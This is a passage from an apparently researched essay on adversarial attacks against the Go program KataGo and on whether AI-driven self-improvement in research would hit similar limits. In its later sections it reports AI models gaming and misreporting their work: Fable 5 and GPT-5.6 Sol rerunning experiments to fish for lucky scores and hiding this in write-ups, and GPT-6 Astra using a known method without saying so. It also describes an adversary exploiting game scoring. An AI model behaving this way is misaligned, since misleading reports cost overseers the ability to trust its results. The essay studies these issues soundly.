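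Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained for a full year on ring positions. They fine-tuned the May adversary against successive KataGo checkpoints as the developers released them. The resulting adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged fewer ring positions after its training, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower attack.

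### The gift attack

To look for other kinds of weakness, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint of the original one, saved before it had learned to build rings. At first, the new adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit and the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers stopped this by scoring such games as worse than the largest ordinary loss. The adversary then found an attack that didn't involve rings and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

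In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't take back the one stone it expected to recapture. A simplified version needs three neighboring points in a row, A, B and C. KataGo has a stone on B, while A and C are empty. The adversary occupies all the other points next to A and B, and KataGo occupies those next to C. The adversary's group is surrounded and has only one eye elsewhere, so it should die.

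1. KataGo plays A. Its stones on A and B now have a single liberty, at C.
2. The adversary plays C and captures both stones. Its stone on C has a single liberty, at B.
3. KataGo wants to play B and capture the stone on C. This would leave a KataGo stone on B and empty points at A and C, exactly as before step 1, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. After KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary fills B. The empty point A is now its second eye, and the group lives.

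KataGo could have avoided this by playing C instead of A, or by leaving the area alone. Some versions of superko allow the recapture, because they forbid repeating a position only when the same player is to move. Even then the gift is pointless, because the exchange only restores the old position with the adversary to move.

By move 24 of a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these attacks, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206 it repeatedly offered the adversary pairs of stones, at first without harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another pair there would give it the second eye it needed. KataGo offered that pair at move 344. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

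In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep in both the policy and value estimates. He found that switching between versions of the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions, although one of its inputs marks moves that superko forbids. Similar shapes are fairly common in normal games, where a different order of moves usually makes them harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and ignores the rare cases where superko matters.

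The gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more, since the damage is only a few moves away. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten earlier networks by hand, also won with it when KataGo used one visit per move. Several of his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. The attack still revealed a new kind of weakness, which a year of training on rings had not fixed. Older networks probably had it too, since Wu found that they misjudged the same positions.

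### A second repair and a bigger ring

After Tseng and colleagues reported both attacks, Wu added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from 91%. The ring adversary from December won 3% at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. This repair took effect faster than the first one, which took several hundred million training steps to greatly reduce the original adversary's win rate.

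Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were longer and larger than before. They stopped training while the adversary was still improving, because games against a victim with so much search had come to require a lot of compute.

A person could learn this attack too. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts. With the earlier, narrower ring attack, he had failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. To make it work, he had to threaten another valuable group when KataGo had its last chance to save its ring.

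### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether many rounds of attack and defence before release could make a program robust. They began with the 40-block KataGo network from 2022 and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim.

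During the defence half of each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play games but only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so the adversary games supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, while a share of 5% or less made it learn the defence more slowly.

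This is far more attack data than KataGo's public run used. The victim also faced a live adversary instead of hand-written positions, so nobody had to understand the attack to defend against it.

At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, but it rarely reached 100%. The victims also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. Their training data still included games from all those rounds, which made forgetting unlikely. Each adversary's old games dropped out of its training data within the next round, but it could still beat the earlier victims.

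The last victim beat the original adversary and the eight adversaries from earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, trained against this victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It learned to build a small diamond of four stones and let the victim surround it with a ring. In a sample game from *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary finished the diamond by move 39, the victim closed the ring by move 80, and the adversary surrounded the ring at move 193. The ring could no longer be saved by then, though the adversary didn't capture it until move 231.

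The nine rounds also made the victim worse at ordinary Go. The network from before the first round won 66% of games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk because they cared more about robustness. A developer who wants the strongest player would have to give up some strength for a defence that a new adversary can still beat.

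### New attackers

The ninth adversary was developed from the eight before it, but an outside attacker would normally have no access to the earlier victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final victim. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It had not yet learned to build rings, but learned to during this training.

This adversary gets the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays one of the empty points, the player can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any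 of several adversary stones that had one liberty left.

The bamboo-joint adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary started from the finished ring adversary and learned to pass on its first few turns before building a ring. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. (Its attack works with Black only because a default KataGo setting stops the victim from answering a pass with a pass, which would win the game on komi.)

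The table lists the main results. The last column compares the compute used for each adversary with the compute used for its victim.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Attack's share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
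| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
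| Final victim of the nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Early passes | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Early passes | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues reported that the original attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues put the figure at 10% because they estimate that KataGo's training took more compute.

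### What attack and defence cost

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195. A victim can learn to stop a known attack with little compute because it already plays Go well and games against the adversary expose the exact mistake to correct. The adversary has to search for a new mistake, which requires many games against a victim whose search makes every game compute-intensive.

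KataGo's own repair probably took even less compute. The public run used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network without ring training and the May 2024 network. If 0.3% of its games started from ring positions and took as much compute as other games, the repair used about 55 GPU-days. Getting from the original adversary to the one that beat the May 2024 network took about 1,450 GPU-days, or 8% of what KataGo's run used in that time.

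By these figures, the defender has the advantage only once the attack is known. A developer who wants to find attacks before anyone else must supply the compute for both attack and defence, and Tseng and colleagues ran out after nine rounds. An outside attacker needs only one new attack that works, and a released network can't adapt to it.

### Does the repair generalize?

The results can be read as a failure to generalize. To a human player, the ring attacks are all variants of one trick. An amateur who understands it can save the ring by capturing the adversary's stones inside it in time, almost regardless of their exact shape. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if its opponents can't lead it into game-losing mistakes that an ordinary human would avoid. None of the defended programs they tested meets that standard.

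The variants may be less alike to the network than they look to people. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists about ten ways ring positions can differ. Even if each had only two settings, there would be about 1,000 combinations, and an adversary needs only one that the network misjudges.

Another reading is that the repairs made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of games against the unrepaired network even when the network used ten million visits. No published attack on a repaired network has won more than 56% at 65,536 visits, and the two adversaries that started without help from the nine rounds nearly always lost at 4,096. Attacks also came to need more compute during the nine rounds. The first adversary reached victims with 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days, while the fourth used 1,195 GPU-days and still missed its target against a victim with 256 visits.

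There is weaker evidence that attacks on KataGo's public networks came to require more compute. Fine-tuning an adversary took about 1,150 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,100 for December 2023 and 290 for May 2024. Each adversary started from an earlier one, and the third had a simpler training schedule than the second, so these figures don't establish whether KataGo became easier or harder to attack. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks had received more ring training than the May 2023 network, yet their adversaries did better at 4,096 visits than the May 2023 network's adversary did.

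Low win rates at high search are also hard to interpret. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The bamboo-joint adversary could have been close to a similar jump when its training stopped. Its 4% win rate doesn't show that the victim is safe at 4,096 visits, because the ninth adversary won 59% of games at that setting.

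The repairs therefore protect well against attackers who reuse a known strategy, but less well against an attacker who can train a new adversary on a copy of the network. If only a few ring variants matter, more rounds of training should eventually cover them all. If as many matter as Wu suggests, a network would need to learn a rule that covers all rings, and training on one variant after another has so far not produced one.

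Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks faster, learning more from each attack, and training with a population of players. They also suggest updating the victim while the adversary is still training against it.

### The networks of 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest official KataGo network against which anyone has published a newly trained attack. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger 28-block networks that came out that month, because their attack software would have needed changes to run them. The strong networks that KataGo added in March and April 2026 also seem untested.

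No published test appears to show whether the transformers that KataGo has used for self-play since August 2026 still misjudge cyclic groups. KataGo's *About This Run* announces the switch to transformers but doesn't mention cyclic groups.

Earlier experiments don't settle whether KataGo's new transformers are vulnerable to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost to one, but its training didn't include KataGo's special starting positions. The new transformers probably did train on games that began with rings on the board, and nobody has published an attack on a transformer trained this way.

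Wu's test positions would be an easy first check, because anyone can load them and see how a new network evaluates each ring. Matches against the existing adversaries would be a second check. A network that failed either would clearly still have the weakness, but passing both would be weak evidence that it was fixed, since the December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary and was still beatable. A serious test would require fine-tuning an adversary against the new transformers and playing it at several search settings. That training took between 290 and 1,700 GPU-days for the attacks on KataGo's earlier repaired networks.

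## Whether self-improvement in AI research would meet the same limits

People sometimes use the record of Go programs to predict what will happen when AI systems help to build their successors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Self-play in Go has perfect rules and a free, exact score after every game.
2. With a fixed method, its gains per unit of compute still shrink, and some bad mistakes survive millions of games.
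3. AI systems that write their own training tasks or do AI research get less reliable feedback.
4. Their progress will therefore slow at least as early, and they will keep at least as many hidden weaknesses.

KataGo kept getting stronger for years while it still misjudged rings of stones. AI systems could likewise speed up research a great deal and still have serious blind spots.

The argument also assumes that the loops are alike except in their feedback. Most of the limits in Go had little to do with the score. Ratings flattened because networks were too small, searches too short or learning rates too high, and blind spots lasted because games rarely reached the relevant positions. Worse feedback would add to these problems, but a loop that had it could still do better if it had fewer of the other problems.

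### Which features of Go carry over

Go has an exact verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is right. Some parts of AI research have one nearly as good, since a developer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But no procedure can check whether a research question is worth asking, and many experiments have noisy results.

Noise matters most when an agent can choose which result to report. Suppose an agent tests a useless change ten times and reports the best score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the change will seem to improve the score by about 1.5 points on average. A Go developer could catch the same error by playing more games, but in AI research another test may take thousands of GPU-hours.

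Self-play Go agents developed blind spots even though their games were scored exactly, because training corrected only the mistakes that affected a game's result. Better verifiers for AI research would similarly leave mistakes uncorrected in cases that aren't tested.

The goal in Go is also fixed, so improvements can build on each other for years. In AI research, people replace benchmarks when models solve them, and they disagree about what a good model should do. This makes progress harder to measure but gives people a chance to notice what the old benchmarks missed. KataGo's rating had no similar check until outsiders attacked the program.

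*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists other features that make Go easy to learn: the game is deterministic, players see the whole board, and programs can simulate games with little computation. AI research lacks most of these features. More mistakes can go unnoticed in a broader domain, but the breadth can also help a system recognize them. A language model trained on text about counting errors in loops might apply the idea to a new case, whereas KataGo learned only from Go.

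Exploitability is less of a problem for AI research than for Go, because an experiment doesn't adapt to defeat a training method the way an opponent can adapt to defeat a Go agent. A training method can therefore work without being safe against every possible opponent. The problem returns when an AI system is trained to raise a score, because training then reinforces whatever raises it, including behavior that exploits errors in how the score is calculated.

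### A Go network can't redesign its own training

AlphaZero improves its network but leaves its learning algorithm unchanged. KataGo's largest gains in efficiency came from people who changed the method, and a stronger network didn't make those people better at improving it. An AI system that does AI research could improve the method as well.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let T(n) be the time that researchers need for the *n*th doubling of training efficiency, meaning that the same training result takes half the compute. After each doubling, the next one takes *h* times as much work because the easy ideas are gone, but better AI makes research *s* times as fast:

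T(n+1) = T(n) · h/s

Progress speeds up if *s* is greater than *h* and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *h* is 1.3 and *s* is 1.4, the tenth doubling takes about 6 months. If *h* is 1.4 and *s* is 1.3, it takes about 23 months.

In Go, *s* is 1, since a better Go player doesn't speed up research on training methods. Go's history is therefore some evidence of how quickly ideas run out, but not of how much AI could speed up the search for new ones. Logarithmic returns to compute also leave open whether self-improvement in AI research would meet the same limits. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of rating points, so does each doubling of efficiency, and ratings rise faster when the doublings come faster.

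The model can't predict how long an acceleration would last. Research also needs experiments, and if a shortage of chips delays them, faster thinking will eventually stop helping and *s* will fall toward 1.

Researchers could test this directly by letting AI agents change KataGo's training method under a fixed compute budget, with its rating as the only goal. They could measure whether each generation of agents finds improvements faster, then train an adversary against the resulting network. The agents would have little reason to fix a weakness that ordinary opponents don't exploit, because fixing it would barely raise the rating.

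### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". AlphaGo Zero led to renewed debate in October 2017.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson, who had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialized components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better. It also had a simpler design than AlphaGo and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to far stronger than any human, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky concluded that capabilities can jump even before self-improvement begins.

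Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that do particular jobs better than people, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most practical problems still require complicated combinations of tools, so success in a narrow domain is little evidence that a simple design could run a whole economy. In another post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that large individual innovations are rare and that most gains come from many small improvements made in practice.

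Later events in Go support parts of both arguments. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance, and its simple method also worked in chess and shogi. But there is less support for Yudkowsky's point about one laboratory pulling ahead. By 2019, Wu had overtaken ELF OpenGo with a small fraction of its compute. Wu's improvements also look like Hanson's small lumps, since no single one accounted for most of the gain.

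Outside Go, language models have strengthened Yudkowsky's case that a simple design can be general. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. He noted that they used a standard transformer and a lot of compute to beat more specialized programs. This bears on Hanson's main objection more directly than another board game would. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view.

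Neither argument is about hidden weaknesses. A system could come to dominate a field as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did and still lose to a simple attack.

### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful answers. People usually supply the tasks for RL, but two systems from 2025 generate their own.

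*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single model to write and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code and rejects programs that fail, are unsafe or give different results from run to run. The accepted tasks go into a collection from which the model draws examples when it writes new ones.

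The model also gets a reward for writing tasks of useful difficulty. If *p* is the share of its attempts that solve a task, the reward for having written it is:

reward = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 if p = 0 or p = 1

A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while a task that it always or never solves earns nothing. Giving no reward for tasks that are never solved keeps impossible tasks out of training, but it also removes any reward for finding a kind of task that the model always gets wrong. A program with a complete blind spot could therefore train for a long time without training on tasks that expose it. The regret-guided method for Go instead returns to positions that the program has misjudged.

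Training raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On the kinds of task used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. The smallest model's plateau resembles the Go runs in which a small network stopped benefiting from more games.

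R-Zero, the other system, has no separate program to check its answers. It starts with two copies of a language model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match that one.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, with most of the gain in the first round. Meanwhile, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, because the challenger's questions got harder and the solver's votes became less reliable.

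Voting can't correct a mistake that the solver makes most of the time. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. With enough votes, the wrong answer nearly always wins, and training then makes it more common. Something similar happens in Go when both sides misjudge a doomed group as safe and neither attacks it. But the rules of Go still score the finished game correctly, while R-Zero uses its wrong answers as training targets.

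These results support a narrow version of the argument from Go. Weaker feedback adds a new way for training to stall, and a model's size limits what it can gain even with an exact check. The results don't show how far self-improvement in AI research can go, because neither system redesigns its own training. Both also start with a model trained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

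### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

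METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier results were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

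METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

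In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated what doubling the rate of growth in capability would require. In the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by training efficiency, so their growth rates add. If efficiency used to provide half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before for the combined rate to double. If efficiency used to provide two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast.

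Faster efficiency gains in turn require much faster work. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ √labour · √experiment compute

If only labour increases, a threefold gain requires nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the gain. Researchers need more help to maintain the pace as the easier ideas run out, which brings the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra's figure is also derived from assumptions, not measured directly.

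If Anthropic's researchers also had more compute for experiments, AI labour would explain less of the company's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has one of 0.45. Making efficiency gains 2.5 times as fast would require a 5.3-fold increase in labour alone, but only a 2.5-fold increase in each input if both grew together. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. That conclusion doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, since experiment compute is a separate input, but it depends on how much Anthropic expanded its experiment compute.

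OpenAI's data show a different kind of acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for tracking how well models predict text after pretraining. The usual measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

loss = −average of ln(p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models tested on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

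A loop about to run out of improvements shouldn't produce this curve, but the curve doesn't show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. In that case, the decline should slow again once the company has caught up. If AI is finding the improvements, the fast decline could continue, so the next few models will help distinguish the two explanations.

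*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss also misses improvements from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Similarly, how well ELF OpenGo predicted human moves was an incomplete measure of its strength.

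The acceleration may also be uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time developers began using much more RL and longer reasoning. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training may have paid little attention to this kind of work. If so, progress would be fastest where developers have good feedback and use it, which would fit the argument from Go better than a general slowdown would.

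The evidence so far counts against the claim that AI-assisted research must already be stalling. It is much weaker evidence about a self-improvement loop without people, because Anthropic's researchers still take part in the work. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also warns that limits on compute, real-world data or something nobody has yet recognized could slow progress later.

### What faster progress can hide

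A capability index, like an Elo rating, can miss weaknesses that nobody has tested for. METR's figures and OpenAI's loss curve therefore provide evidence about the speed of progress but almost none about hidden weaknesses.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique. For comparison, they used a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper describing that method.

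Sol's technique appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. After correcting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they attribute even that to existing methods Sol had copied. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups largely hid this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

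The low scores are a visible limitation that a future model may overcome. The misleading write-ups are closer to a blind spot, since a developer who trusted them would have adopted a useless method. They also slow research down, because people have to check the results. Because the study used only one human method for comparison, it can't show how common either problem is.

Newer models that probably knew the human method did better but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra based its solution on a partial version of the method without saying so. Evidently, the models had trouble carrying out an idea even when they knew it.

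In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on either question.

Both studies are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If people choose the questions and check the answers, agents that are good at engineering can save them a lot of time. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to look for systematic mistakes in KataGo, but neither study included a test like that. An AI system doing research could pass every ordinary check and still favour a certain kind of flawed experiment, especially if the systems checking its work had learned from the same data.

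### Is Go an easy or a hard case for robustness?

Go may make programs look unusually fragile. One mistake can lose a whole game, and the opponent tries to cause one with every move. Wang and colleagues' adversary could play millions of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses or get help. KataGo also had no broader knowledge that might have helped it recognize an unfamiliar ring of stones. A research group, by contrast, can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or drop a bad idea before it does much harm.

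In other ways, it should be unusually easy to make a Go program robust. An attacker can only make legal moves on a board with 361 points, and both players see everything. The program can search ahead to check its judgment, and it can generate as many training games as its developers have the computing power to run. A perfect player would have no weaknesses to exploit. The developers also knew what the ring attack looked like, but their repairs didn't stop new versions of it. A language model has to handle a far larger range of inputs, and there is often no reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

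Whether self-improvement in AI research would meet the same limits depends on how people use the system. An AI that proposes experiments for careful people to repeat has protections that KataGo lacked. If the same AI also chose the tests, judged the results and trained its successor, most of those protections would disappear. It would also have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which decided whether KataGo won.
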